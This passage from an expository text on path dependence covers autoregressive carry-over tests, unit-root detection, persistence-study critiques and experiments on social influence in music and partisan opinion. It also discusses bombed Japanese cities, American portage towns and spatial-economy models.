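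Any error in the equation would carry over into this calculation, and hidden variables are probably the most serious source of error. The equation is the same for all 148 countries, so any lasting difference between them that the three state variables do not capture ends up in the drift or the noise. Suppose that oil revenue keeps some rich countries undemocratic whatever their past, while other rich countries would become democratic from any starting point. The data would show two regions of attraction at high incomes, and a reader of the equation could wrongly conclude that a country's early position, rather than its oil, decides between them. The biased coins raised the same problem. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that each unit has only one history, and that pooling histories requires a judgement about which ones are comparable. They also used correlations over time and simulations to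 test whether their states leave out much memory. Such tests can show that something is missing, but not whether it is a fixed trait or the effect of an earlier accident.

Rules that change over time cause the opposite error. Suppose an institution can take one of two forms. It switches with probability 10 per cent a year during its first decade and 0.1 per cent a year afterwards, once people have built their lives around it. An analyst who assumes constant rules would estimate a switching rate of about 1.1 per cent a year over the first century. At that rate, the effect of the form in place after ten years would halve every 31 years, but it actually halves every 346. The analyst would therefore miss the entrenchment that Page's category of a changing process is meant to capture. Bramson also assumes constant probabilities and leaves models with changing ones to future work.

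This assumption can be relaxed when the data are dense enough, as they are for English words. Words associated with rationality became more frequent until about 1980 and then less frequent, while words associated with emotion did the reverse. Bae and colleagues let the equation for these words vary with the calendar year, and the fitted drift changed direction along with the trend. Because the equation accounted for the reversal, the average exogeneity score stayed near its expected value throughout. With a fixed equation, the same decades would probably have looked like a series of improbable events. The researchers could estimate a changing equation because they had 364 words with 85 closely spaced observations each. For the 25 historical regions, they judged the record too sparse to distinguish the effect of the date from that of a society's condition, so they kept the equation fixed for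 all 5,600 years.

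## Estimating path dependence from time series and regressions

Bae and colleagues could let their equation change over time only for English words, because for those they had hundreds of long series. Many claims of path dependence rest on much less data, such as one annual series for one country or a single comparison of a present map with a past one. Researchers usually estimate how much of each value in a series carries over into the next, while with maps they regress present outcomes on causes in the distant past.

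### The carry-over parameter

The simplest model of a series in which each value carries over part of the last is

yₜ = c + ρyₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here c stands for current outside conditions, uₜ is a random shock, and ρ is the carry-over parameter, which econometricians call the autoregressive parameter. A shock of 10 points leaves 10ρ points after one period and 10ρ² after two. If ρ is 0.9, about 35 per cent of the shock remains after ten periods (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35) and 0.5 per cent after fifty. If ρ is 1, the whole shock remains permanently.

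When ρ is below 1, the series also tends to return to the level c/(1 − ρ). With c = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this level is 10. On average, a series that starts at 0 reaches 6.5 after ten periods, and one that starts at 20 falls to 13.5. After fifty periods both averages are within 0.1 of 10. *Conference on Path Dependence*, the report on the 2010 Minnesota meeting, therefore classes stationary autoregressive processes, whose shocks fade in this way, as outcome dependent but not equilibrium dependent.

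Jackson and Kollman, the political scientists whose criteria Galbraith and Kay applied to the typewriter, built a test on this arithmetic in *A Formulation of Path Dependence with an Empirical Example* (2010). They show that in common dynamic models path dependence requires a carry-over parameter that varies over time and equals 1 at some point. If the parameter never equals 1, the long-run outcome depends only on current outside conditions. Their *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* (2012) distinguishes processes in which early conditions continue to matter, processes in which only recent history matters, and processes in which history does not matter at all (ρ = 0 in the equation above).

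If the parameter ρ stays at 1 and shocks have constant size, the series is a random walk. It wanders further and further without settling, so there is no equilibrium for early events to select. If ρ varies, the portion of a shock that survives is the product of all the later values of ρ. Suppose voters' loyalties are loose at first and then harden, so that ρ is 0.9 for the five periods after a shock and 1 from then on. Then 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the shock is permanent. If ρ is instead 1 for five periods and then returns to 0.9 for good, every shock eventually fades. Reaching 1 is therefore not sufficient for path dependence, and Jackson and Kollman call it only a necessary condition.

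The urns fit this description. In the Pólya urn the expected share after the next draw equals the current share, so the carry-over parameter is exactly 1. The share still settles, because each new ball moves it less than the one before. The conference report notes that the size of the random component matters as well as the parameter. In the Balancing urn with N balls, the parameter is 1 − 2/(N + 1). It rises towards 1 as the urn fills, but so slowly that by the time the urn holds 100 balls, only 0.06 per cent of the first draw's effect on the expected share remains.

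Jackson and Kollman estimate the changing parameter by non-linear least squares, choosing the values that minimize the squared gaps between the model's predictions and the data. They tested the method with a Monte Carlo simulation, using artificial data generated from known parameters, and showed that it can recover the parameters that distinguish path dependence from path independence. This is good evidence that the method works on data generated by the model, but it can't show whether a real series follows the model.

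Jackson and Kollman's example with real data uses American civil rights attitudes and *macropartisanship*, which *Macropartisanship Revisited* (2023) defines as the national distribution of Democrats and Republicans at a given time. The standard account, which Michael MacKuen, Robert Erikson and James Stimson based on the years 1953 to 1987, is that more Americans identify with the president's party when times are good. This finding doesn't show whether the process is path dependent, because the response could fade or last. If the carry-over parameter stays below 1, a shift in attitudes moves party loyalty only for as long as the new attitudes persist. If it reaches 1, some of the change in loyalty can outlive the attitudes that caused it. Jackson and Kollman present the example as an illustration of their method, so it does not establish a general result about American parties.

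Bramson, who discussed an earlier version of Jackson and Kollman's work, objected that the test applies only to "specifically parameterized dynamical system models". Jackson and Kollman had already conceded in that version that they had no off-the-shelf tool and that researchers first needed a theoretical model suited to the system.

Fitting one simple autoregressive equation to a single time series can give the wrong answer about path dependence. Suppose a series follows yₜ = 0.5 + 0.5yₜ₋₁ + uₜ whenever its last value was above zero and yₜ = −0.5 + 0.5yₜ₋₁ + uₜ whenever it was below, with shocks between −0.4 and 0.4. A series that starts above zero settles around 1, one that starts below settles around −1, and neither ever crosses zero. Anyone who fits the simple equation to one such series will estimate a coefficient on yₜ₋₁ of about 0.5 and conclude that the start did not matter, although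 it determined the long-run level, because the record contains no evidence of the other resting point. Bramson's measures would not help either, because they require observations of the system from both sides of zero.

### Telling 1 from 0.98

Jackson and Kollman's article has a section entitled "Is Path Dependence Ever Detectable?" The question is reasonable even within their family of models, because the test depends on whether a parameter equals 1, and values slightly below 1 are hard to distinguish from 1 in a short time series.

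If the persistence parameter is 0.98, half of a shock remains after 34 periods, so 50 years of annual data can barely show that the series returns to its average. Estimates also come out too low, because the analyst estimates the average from the same short record, and any series appears to return to its own sample average. When the true value is 1, the average estimate from 50 observations is about 0.9. The Dickey-Fuller test, the usual test for a parameter of 1 (a *unit root*), allows for this bias. With 50 observations, it rejects 1 at the 5 per cent level only if the estimate is below about 0.73. With 100 observations the threshold is about 0.86, and it takes something like 1,000 to raise it to 0.986, which would usually be enough to detect a true value of 0.98. Few political or economic series have 1,000 independent annual readings, and if the parameter reaches 1 during only part of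 the record, even fewer observations are available to detect it.

The econometrics paper *Testing Predictability in the Presence of Persistent Errors* (2024) makes the same point about series whose parameter is slightly below 1. It is hard to tell whether these series are stationary or belong to one of the types econometricians have defined between stationary series and random walks, and the formulas for stationary series approximate them badly in samples of realistic size.

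The difference between an autoregressive parameter of 0.98 and one of 1 matters more over longer horizons. After ten years, 82 per cent of a shock remains at 0.98 and 100 per cent at 1, a difference few historians would care about. After a century, the figures are 13 and 100 per cent. When the Balancing urn and the Pólya urn each hold 100 balls, their parameters are 0.98 and 1, yet only the Pólya urn is equilibrium dependent.

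One response to short series is to stop estimating the parameter. In *Path-Explosive Behaviour in Economic Time Series*, José Francisco Perles Ribes argues that a tourist region's growth depends on a sequence of decisions, such as those about airports and zoning, and that each decision changes the process itself, so there is no fixed parameter to estimate. He proposes describing the shape of the observed path instead, and looks for episodes of *path-explosive* growth, in which a quantity grows at a nearly constant percentage rate.

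The procedure opens a window after four successive periods of accelerating growth. It then applies three conditions. The average acceleration, relative to the level two periods earlier, must be at least 0.001024, the value produced by steady growth of 3.2 per cent a period. Acceleration must be positive in at least 60 per cent of periods. The stability of the growth rate, defined as 1 minus the ratio of its standard deviation to its average (measured in logarithms), must be at least 0.70 in the strict version. Growth that averages 10 per cent passes this last test if its standard deviation is 2 points (a score of 0.8) but fails if it is 5 points (a score of 0.5).

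In simulated series of 80 periods, the strict version passed every series with 10 per cent growth, about 97 per cent of those with 4 per cent growth, and no random walks. It also passed 30 per cent of series in which each shock permanently changes the growth rate. In data on house prices, commodity prices, public debt and Spanish tourism, the procedure detected 15 episodes. Only two met the strict conditions: tourist arrivals in the Balearic Islands from 1964 to 1971 and in Málaga from 1965 to 1972.

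Perles Ribes acknowledges that the method works mainly in retrospect, since an episode must be nearly complete before anyone can assess it, and that some of the thresholds are empirical choices. A more basic limit for the study of path dependence is that steady percentage growth fits both self-reinforcement and outside demand that grows at a steady rate, and neither explanation shows that another outcome was possible. The two Spanish episodes began almost together, when the European package holiday market opened up to the Mediterranean. Perles Ribes regards this as what path dependence predicts, with a common trigger and local reinforcement. But two resorts that merely kept pace with the same boom would produce much the same record.

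### Past states and lasting differences

Observing many units instead of one helps, but it introduces a problem that the economist James Heckman addressed in a 1991 article, *Identifying the Hand of the Past*. People who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year. Unemployment itself may be the cause, for example because skills fade or employers distrust a gap in a CV. Or some people may always have been more likely to be out of work, in which case last year's unemployment only indicates which people they are. Heckman calls the effect of past states *state dependence*, a phrase Page uses differently, and the lasting differences between people *heterogeneity*.

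Suppose that half of all workers have a 10 per cent chance of being unemployed in any year and the other half a 50 per cent chance, whatever happened to them before. Now suppose instead that all workers are alike and that only last year's unemployment matters. With suitable probabilities, the two populations produce identical figures over any two years:

| | Lasting differences | State dependence |
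|---|---|---|
| Unemployed this year, if unemployed last year | 43% | 43% |
| Unemployed this year, if in work last year | 24% | 24% |
| Unemployed this year, if unemployed in both of the last two years | 48% | 43% |
| Effect of placing an unemployed person in a job for a year on next year's risk | None | 19 points lower |

A third year of data separates the effect of past unemployment from lasting differences between workers, but only because we assumed that workers' prospects depend on the last year alone. If every past year of unemployment can matter, no number of years is enough. We saw the same problem earlier with a thousand Pólya urns, which produce the same distribution of records as a thousand coins with biases picked at random. An intervention that changes workers' employment histories without changing their other characteristics would separate the two explanations, as the last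 row of the table shows.

The same confusion affects the carry-over parameter when researchers pool several countries. Suppose countries differ permanently in their average level, these differences have nine times the variance of each country's fluctuations around its own average, and half of a fluctuation carries over to the next year. A regression that ignores the permanent differences will give an estimate of (9 + 0.5)/10 = 0.95. A researcher could then conclude that shocks are nearly permanent, when they are mostly gone after four years.

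The usual remedy is to subtract each country's average before estimating. The estimate is then about 0.5 in a long record and rather less in a short one. But this can also remove the evidence of path dependence. Suppose a group of countries follows the earlier equation with two resting points, and a coin toss decides which side of zero each one starts on. Their permanent differences result entirely from an early accident. Subtracting the averages removes these differences, and the remaining data look path independent. The analyst cannot tell from the regression whether history created a difference or it was always there, and so has to know something about how the countries came to start where they did.

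### Regressions of the present on the distant past

In economics, most statistical evidence that the distant past still matters comes from *persistence studies*. These compare many places at one date and test whether some feature of each place long ago predicts an outcome there today.

The best-known example is "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" (2001), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. They argued that colonisers set up institutions to extract resources where European settlers died in large numbers, and brought protections for property where settlers survived. These institutions outlasted independence. Across 64 former colonies, higher settler mortality goes with weaker protection of property and lower income today. The statistical relation looks strong, with a t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) of about 4. When there is no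 effect, a t-statistic above 2 should occur only about one time in twenty.

Other persistence studies connect medieval pogroms with support for the Nazis, and the slave trade with low incomes in modern Africa. Many report t-statistics of 4 or more. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly suggested that t-statistics this high should worry readers.

Neighbouring places resemble one another, so each adds less information than the analyst assumes. In a later version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 towns on a square and gave them two unrelated variables, one "historical" and one "modern", each consisting of random noise that varied smoothly from place to place. A standard regression of one on the other gave a t-statistic above 2 in 38 per cent of simulations and above 4 in 8 per cent. A researcher would need a t-statistic threshold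 of 4.4 to keep false positives to 5 per cent. The noise was about as dependent as a time series with a carry-over parameter of 0.91, and for estimating an average the 250 towns provided only as much information as about 12 independent ones.

Kelly's 2019 paper applied this idea to 27 studies in leading journals. Replacing the historical variable with spatial noise commonly improved the regression's fit, and when he replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical variable could often still "explain" it. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020) found that effects in 25 studies typically fell by more than half after controls for broad geographical trends.

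Kelly's 2024 paper with the econometrician Timothy Conley covers 30 studies and was published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025. Income, climate, disease and much else change gradually across a map, so two unrelated variables that both change from north to south will be correlated. When Conley and Kelly add simple controls for location, the main result of 10 of the 30 studies becomes insignificant, even with the original standard errors. They then add to each regression a few smooth surfaces that capture the outcome's broad geographic pattern, and calculate the uncertainty from a small number of very large regions, usually four, whose averages should be nearly independent.

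With this procedure, two of the 30 studies remain significant at the 5 per cent level and two more at 10 per cent. For settler mortality, the estimated effect falls by more than half and the t-statistic drops from 4 to 1.5. In a separate test, Conley and Kelly replaced the modern outcome with a simulated one that had the same broad trend but was otherwise unrelated noise. In about 35 per cent of simulations, settler mortality appeared to predict the simulated outcome as strongly as it had predicted the real one in the original regression.

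Conley and Kelly stress that these results do not show that the effects are absent, and conclude that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". They also tested only one leading regression from each article. Their procedure is demanding. With four regions, a result needs a t-statistic of about 3.2 to be significant, so a real effect whose true size is three standard errors would fail to reach significance about half the time. Controlling for smooth surfaces raises a difficulty similar to that of subtracting country averages. If settlers died mainly in the tropics and their deaths did shape institutions, a control for broad geography will remove part of the real effect along with the spurious part.

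Müller and Watson (2024) confirm the basic problem in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*. They define the spatial counterpart of a time series with a parameter of 1 and show that it produces false significance even with the standard corrections for clustering. They also provide tests for this condition and study remedies, including a spatial version of the time-series practice of analysing changes instead of levels.

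Researchers who produce persistence studies have taken up these methods. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) accept that such data can lead to spurious results, and they supply software and a guide for applying Müller and Watson's tests. Becker co-wrote one of the 30 studies that Conley and Kelly re-examined, on Protestantism and literacy in Germany, and Voth co-wrote two, on the medieval pogroms and the Spanish Inquisition. Under the new procedure, the probability of a result at least as strong by chance rose to 12 per cent for the study of Protestantism, 7 per cent for the pogroms and 3 per cent for the Inquisition. The guide does not defend or withdraw any of these findings, and the older results in this literature now need retesting one by one.

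### From a confirmed effect to several equilibria

The Inquisition study, which does best in Conley and Kelly's tests, relates the intensity of persecution in different places to conditions there today. If the relation is real, the effect of persecution has persisted for centuries, but that doesn't imply that Spanish towns have more than one possible long-run level of prosperity.

Spain abolished the Inquisition in 1834. If towns return to a common level and 99 per cent of any gap between them carries over from one year to the next, about 15 per cent of the 1834 gap would remain 190 years later. If the original gap was large enough, the difference would still be detectable today, even though every town was heading for the same equilibrium. A comparison at a single date cannot rule this out. Testing whether the gap is closing requires measurements at several dates, and a short series makes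 it difficult to distinguish a yearly persistence rate of 1 from one of 0.99.

Settler mortality could predict colonial institutions even if they were not path dependent. Mortality was high in some colonies largely because of malaria and yellow fever, which depended on climate. If history ran again with the same climate, settlers would die in the same places, and on Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's account those places would again get extractive institutions. Their theory explains how early institutions lasted, but it makes the outcome depend on a fixed feature of geography, just as a coast with only one harbour would always have its port there. Evidence of path dependence would have to come from otherwise similar colonies with the same mortality that got different institutions through some minor event and kept them. In the regression, such differences are part of the variation that mortality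 leaves unexplained, so even a large and reliable coefficient on mortality gives no evidence of them.

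## Comparing repeated histories in experiments and natural experiments

Each colony had only one history, so no regression can show what it would have become after a different start. An experimenter can start the same process several times under equal conditions and compare the outcomes. Researchers have done this with songs, political opinions and quiz questions. For cities and countries, economists instead look for wars and other events that changed a place for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

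### The music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site popular with American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. The site randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to an independent group, who saw only band and song names. Everyone else entered one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero, and nobody knew that other worlds existed.

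There were two experiments of about 7,000 people each. The first showed the songs in random order. The second listed them by popularity within each world, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

A song's market share is its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. The unpredictability of a song is the average gap between its shares in two worlds:

uᵢ = (sum of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j, k) ÷ (number of pairs)

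Here mᵢⱼ is the share of song i in world j. If a song has 2, 5 and 8 per cent of downloads in three worlds, the gaps between pairs of worlds are 3, 6 and 3 points, and the song's unpredictability is their average, 4 points. Eight worlds give 28 pairs. The overall measure, U, is the average unpredictability of all 48 songs.

Some of this gap is due to chance. In the first experiment a world recorded about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. Even if all the songs were equally good and everyone chose independently, a song's share would differ by about half a percentage point between two such worlds, compared with an average share of 2.1 per cent. Salganik and colleagues therefore made the independent group twice as large as a world, split it at random into halves 1,000 times, and measured the gap between the halves. Pairs of influence worlds were more alike than pairs of independent halves in fewer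 than 1 per cent of comparisons in the first experiment, and in fewer than 0.1 per cent in the second. U was higher in the second experiment than in the first.

Downloads were more unequal in every influence world than in the independent group. So people within a world agreed more about which songs were good, but the favorites varied more from world to world. A historian who knew only one of these worlds would have seen clear winners and could probably have found reasons for their success.

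A song's quality limited how much its success could vary. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by the song's share in the independent group, and better songs did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result occurred.

U is a practical version of Arthur's test, which asks whether the gap between two runs of the same market goes to zero, so we need to know how the gap changes as choices accumulate. Two runs of 100 coin tosses differ by 5.6 percentage points on average in their share of heads, and two runs of 10,000 differ by 0.56. Two Pólya urns differ by about 33 points on average however long they run. Salganik and colleagues found that U was fairly stable as people arrived, which suggests lasting divergence. But the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt later reanalysed the data and found that the influence worlds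 were converging towards the independent one. The record is too short to show which is right, since each world had about 700 visitors and the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none.

Intervening in a process, for example by tampering with the early draws from an urn, gives stronger evidence of influence. *Leading the Herd astray* reports such an intervention, in which 12,207 people used a similar website after the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

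### Which party takes which side

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, asked whether chance could also decide which American party takes which side of a new issue. They recruited 4,581 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, for two experiments with ten worlds each. Participants gave their opinions on up to 20 statements about unfamiliar topics, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight worlds they saw which party had been more likely to agree so far, and the statement appeared in that party's colour. In the other two they did not see this information.

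The researchers measured an issue's alignment as the proportion of Democrats who agreed minus the proportion of Republicans who agreed. In the version framed as an opinion survey, no issue divided the parties significantly in the two worlds without information. Among people who identified strongly with their party, the average gap was 0.29 in the other eight worlds, compared with 0.10 in the two without information.

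On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Democrats favoured a statement about genetic information in two worlds while Republicans opposed it, and in two other worlds the sides were reversed. An issue's alignment differed by 0.28 on average between two influence worlds. With about 230 people in a world, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.07. (The paper prints 0.006 for people without information, which is too small for groups of this size.)

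The alignment of the first ten people on an issue had a correlation of 0.67 with the alignment of everyone who followed, so it accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance, compared with 83 per cent for the first ten draws in the Pólya urn. Alignment in the worlds without information had a correlation of only 0.18 with the outcomes in the influence worlds. Lasting differences between groups, the difficulty in Heckman's unemployment problem, can explain little of the correlation between early and later alignment, because people were assigned to worlds at random.

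The second version was a game in which people tried to win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree. Before predicting, they had to choose an explanation for the alignment they had seen. This seems to have drawn their attention to the content of the statement, and 38 per cent of their predictions went against the information on the screen. The correlation with the first ten people fell to 0.42, and the correlation with the worlds without information was 0.69. Outcomes were therefore less arbitrary when people thought about the issue.

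Macy and colleagues' design makes lasting divergence more likely than the music market's did. In the music market, each download of an unpopular song raised its count and so weakened the signal for the next visitor. Macy and colleagues showed only which party was ahead, so a dissenter affected what later participants saw only by changing which party led. They found no convergence between the first, middle and last thirds of participants, though they could not rule it out over a longer run. They defend showing only the leader by arguing that people outside the laboratory usually know which party backs a position but not by how much. If people do know the margin, the experiment overstates how durable such divisions are.

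### When a narrow majority is enough

In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues (2026) try to explain why some experiments end in lasting divergence and others do not. They use "lock-in" in a narrower sense than any in the earlier table, to mean a lasting majority for the less appealing of two options.

Let A be the less appealing option. The probability that the next person chooses A depends on its current share x, as in the urn functions described earlier. Two quantities matter when the options are nearly tied:

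- *d* is the difference in appeal. When exactly half of the earlier people chose A, the next person chooses B with a probability d higher than the probability of choosing A.
- *M* is the marginal majority effect, the jump in A's probability as its share moves from just below one half to just above it.

At a tie, the next person chooses A with probability (1 − d)/2. When A's share is just above one half, this probability rises by M/2, to ½ + (M − d)/2. If M is greater than d, the new probability exceeds one half, so a small lead for A tends to persist, and A has a positive chance of holding a majority forever. With M = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the next person chooses A with probability 0.45 at a tie, 0.55 when A is just ahead and 0.35 when it is just behind.

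The paper gives a minimum for A's chance of a lasting majority, which we can derive for these numbers:

1. From a tie, A takes the lead with probability 0.45.
2. Once ahead by one, A gains the next person with probability at least 0.55. The chance that its lead never disappears is then at least 1 − 0.45/0.55, or about 18 per cent.
3. From a tie, A therefore takes a permanent lead without another tie at least 0.45 × 0.18 = 8.2 per cent of the time.
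4. B takes the lead with probability 0.55. In the worst case for A, B never loses it.
5. Any other result is a return to a tie, where the contest starts again. A's chance is therefore at least 0.082/(0.082 + 0.55), or 13 per cent.

If people respond only to which option leads, not to the size of the lead, A's exact chance is 24 per cent. Its share settles at either 55 or 35 per cent. The earlier three-person rule led to a lopsided market of about 85 to 15, but a jump at one half can keep a worse option at a narrow majority indefinitely.

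Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on three experiments with 57 questions. In one, people chose between pairs of paintings, songs and other items. The experimenters gave the less appealing item a false lead of about 110 choices to 10 in one run, but after 3,500 people it was behind on all seven questions. In Macy and colleagues' survey, the party naturally less inclined to agree with a statement finished ahead in at least one world on 19 of 20 issues. In the third experiment, the less popular answer won on some quiz questions. People followed bare majorities most on geometry, where many were unsure of the answer.

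The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one run on 28 of the 29 questions where M exceeded d, and on 5 of the 26 where it did not.

This criterion is generous, because a single short run is enough. Suppose everyone chooses alone and picks A 45 per cent of the time. A still wins a majority in about 13 per cent of runs of 100 people, so at least one of fifteen runs would show "lock-in" about 88 per cent of the time. Questions with a small d would therefore often pass the test without any influence. The researchers found that M − d explained the results considerably better than d alone. However, they estimated M and d from the same data in which they counted the outcomes, and a test on separate subsets gave only moderate support.

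The condition is relevant to the dispute about inferior technologies. Under it, an early lead can protect a slightly worse product, a case that the Betamax evidence left open. An early lead can protect a much worse product only if people care a great deal about which product is ahead.

### Bombed cities and portage towns

After the shock of the false 110-to-10 lead, the system returned to where it would have gone anyway. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) studies a much larger shock, the Allied bombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War. The damage varied greatly between cities, often for reasons unrelated to their economies. Cities in the north were mostly out of range, and Nagasaki was hit only because cloud hid the primary target.

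They assumed that each city has a normal share of the national population, and estimated ρ, the fraction of any deviation from that share that persists. Regressing a city's growth after the war on its growth during the war gives a coefficient of ρ − 1, which is −1 if cities recover completely and 0 if their losses are permanent. Unlike most researchers who use time series, they could measure the shock directly, using deaths and destroyed buildings per head. These two measures explained 41 per cent of the variance in wartime growth.

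Across 303 cities, the estimate for growth from 1947 to 1960 was −1.05, so the typical city had regained its relative size by 1960. With a control for prewar growth, the estimate is −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, which implies that about a quarter of the loss remained after 13 years and none after 18. Government reconstruction money had little effect.

Returning refugees could explain much of the recovery, but not all of it. The bombs immediately killed at least 20.8 per cent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's, yet both cities returned to their earlier growth trends. Davis and Weinstein conclude that lasting features of a location, such as a river, a coast or a plain, determine the broad pattern of settlement, while increasing returns affect how concentrated it is.

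Evidence from the United States points the other way. Towns grew up at portages, where boatmen had to carry cargo overland, for example around a waterfall. Bleakley and Lin (2012) found that these sites still matter for where people live, although their original advantage became obsolete long ago. They interpret this as path dependence. The case is useful because the features that first attract settlers to a place, such as climate or a harbour, usually remain, whereas the portage towns outlasted their original attraction.

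The two studies changed opposite things:

| | What the event changed | What it left in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cities | Population and buildings | The advantages of the site | Cities regained their size |
| American portage towns | The advantage of the site | Population and buildings | Towns remained |

A system with more than one equilibrium can produce both results. Suppose an ordinary site can support either a town of 50,000 or a city of 400,000, because firms and workers want to be near one another. Above 150,000 people it grows towards 400,000, and below that it shrinks towards 50,000. A city of 400,000 that loses a fifth of its people still has 320,000 and recovers. It would have to lose more than 62.5 per cent to end up as a town. Suppose also that the portage trade once brought a settlement to 200,000 people. When the trade ends, the settlement is still above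 150,000 and keeps growing, while a similar site that never had a portage stays at 50,000.

Recovery from a shock does not show that there is only one equilibrium, because the shock may have been too small to push the system into another. Davis and Weinstein mention a theoretical model in which a large enough shock permanently changes the relative size of regions, and they conclude only that such changes are not typical. Their regression describes the typical city, so if 300 cities recovered and three did not, the estimate would hardly change. Bombing may also be a weak test because deaths averaged about 1 per cent in the cities that had any. Most people who had fled could therefore expect their neighbours and employers to return, which gave them a reason to go back.

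The portage towns do not prove that several equilibria exist either, since they might be declining very slowly. Bleakley and Lin compare two explanations that involve sunk costs, meaning past spending that people cannot recover. With decreasing returns, a town survives because its houses and roads are already there, and it should shrink as they wear out. If 2 per cent of them wore out each year and nobody replaced them, about 5 per cent would be left after 150 years. With increasing returns, each generation has a reason to rebuild because other people are still there. The second explanation better accounts for towns that survived more than a century after their advantage ended.

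### Persistence and several steady states in one model

In *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy* (2020), Allen and Donaldson offer a way to distinguish long-lasting but temporary effects (persistence) from permanent ones (path dependence). Their model covers many American localities, linked by trade and migration, from 1800 to 2000. A place's productivity and attractiveness to residents depend on how many people live there now (contemporaneous spillovers) and how many lived there a period earlier (historical spillovers). Crowding can make the contemporaneous effect negative, while houses and sewers that earlier residents built can make the historical one positive.

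Two towns with equal natural advantages are enough to show how this works. Ignore the costs of trade and migration, and suppose that people do not look ahead. Let rₜ be the logarithm of the ratio between the towns' populations in generation t. Let a be the strength of the contemporaneous spillovers, b the strength of the historical ones, and θ the strength with which people respond to differences between the towns. Then

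rₜ = θ·a·rₜ + θ·b·rₜ₋₁, so rₜ = [θb/(1 − θa)] rₜ₋₁

If θa is below 1, each starting point leads to only one future. If θ(a + b) is also below 1 and b is positive, the fraction in brackets is less than 1 in absolute value, so any gap between the towns eventually closes. If θ(a + b) is above 1, gaps grow and history determines which town ends up larger. The table uses θ = 2 and a = −0.3, and one town starts 10 per cent smaller than the other.

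| Historical spillover b | Gap carried over per generation | Smaller town's shortfall after four generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 1.6% | Equal towns |
| 0.75 | 94% | 7.8% | Equal towns |
| 0.9 | 113% | 15.5% | The larger town takes everyone |

With b = 0.75 the shock is persistent but not path dependent, and an observer who saw only four generations could easily confuse it with the last case. Allen and Donaldson obtain the same kind of result in their full model, where people look ahead. Contemporaneous spillovers determine whether each starting point has a single future, and the sum of both kinds of spillover determines whether several steady states exist. A process can therefore follow a unique path from every starting point and still have several possible long-run outcomes.

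To estimate the spillovers, they needed changes that affected workers and employers separately. They used shifts in the value of different crops to measure changes in local productivity, and the changing importance of extreme temperatures, for example after air conditioning arrived, to measure changes in a place's appeal to residents. They found modest effects on productivity and a substantial positive historical effect on appeal.

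They then simulated other histories. They paired places of similar size in 1900, such as Buffalo (436,000 people) and Cincinnati (412,000), and in each of 100 simulations gave each pair an even chance of swapping their 1900 productivities. Everything else stayed the same before and after. In the median place, losing 10 per cent of its population to such a one-off shock in 1900 left it about 4 per cent smaller in 2000.

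If the effect faded at a constant rate, about 99 per cent of it would carry over each year, and about 14 per cent would remain after two centuries. Whether it ever disappears depends on the size of the historical spillover. The swaps had permanent effects across much, but not all, of the 95 per cent confidence interval for that spillover. Two centuries of data therefore do not determine whether the American economy has several steady states.

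Some of the simulated histories also ended with almost twice the total welfare of others. That difference depends on the estimated spillovers holding far into the future, and Allen and Donaldson call the long simulations "undoubtedly a heroic exercise".

The model also affects how we should read the persistence studies in the previous section. In the simulations, a brief advantage left a trace for a century because people attract other people. A lasting difference between two regions therefore doesn't by itself show that the institutions behind the original difference also lasted.

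### The case for controlled designs and its limits

Vergne and Durand argued in 2010 that researchers studying path dependence should move away from historical case studies towards simulations, experiments and counterfactual investigation. Their definition requires that another outcome was possible, which a single historical record cannot show. Salganik and colleagues could show that a song's success in one world was partly accidental only because they could compare it with the song's success in seven other worlds.

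The methods have different limits, however. A simulation can run thousands of times, but the runs vary only in ways the model allows. If Allen and Donaldson's equations leave out something that keeps cities in place, all 100 simulated histories leave it out too. Experiments use real people, whose behaviour can surprise the researcher, as the contrarian predictions in Macy and colleagues' game did, but experiments have to be small and short.

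Salganik and Watts (2009) quote the sociologist Morris Zelditch, who put the general objection as a question in 1969: "Can you study an army in a laboratory?" They repeated the music experiment with participants who differed considerably from the original ones in demographics, behaviour and preferences, and obtained similar results. This is good evidence that the findings do not depend on one group of teenagers, but it doesn't show whether they extend from song lists to institutions.

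The music experiments lasted 69 and 83 days, and people could take part only once and could not discuss the songs. At most one of the four sources of reinforcement that Pierson takes from Arthur was present, the tendency to back what others back. Nobody had to pay set-up costs, learn a skill or rely on a law. No group earned its living from a particular song, so none had a reason to defend one the way insurers and employers defended private health cover in the United States.

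The direction of the resulting error is uncertain. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real cultural markets, where advertising and critics also play a role, and the sources of reinforcement missing from the experiments should make institutions even harder to dislodge than songs. But institutions also last long enough to attract organised opponents, and a small laboratory world usually ends before any slow correction could appear. An experiment can measure how strongly people follow a bare majority, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues show what that strength implies for two options on a screen. Applying the result to a constitution would require separately estimating what its supporters stand to lose and how often its opponents get a chance to change it.

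## Lock-in of long-run trajectories

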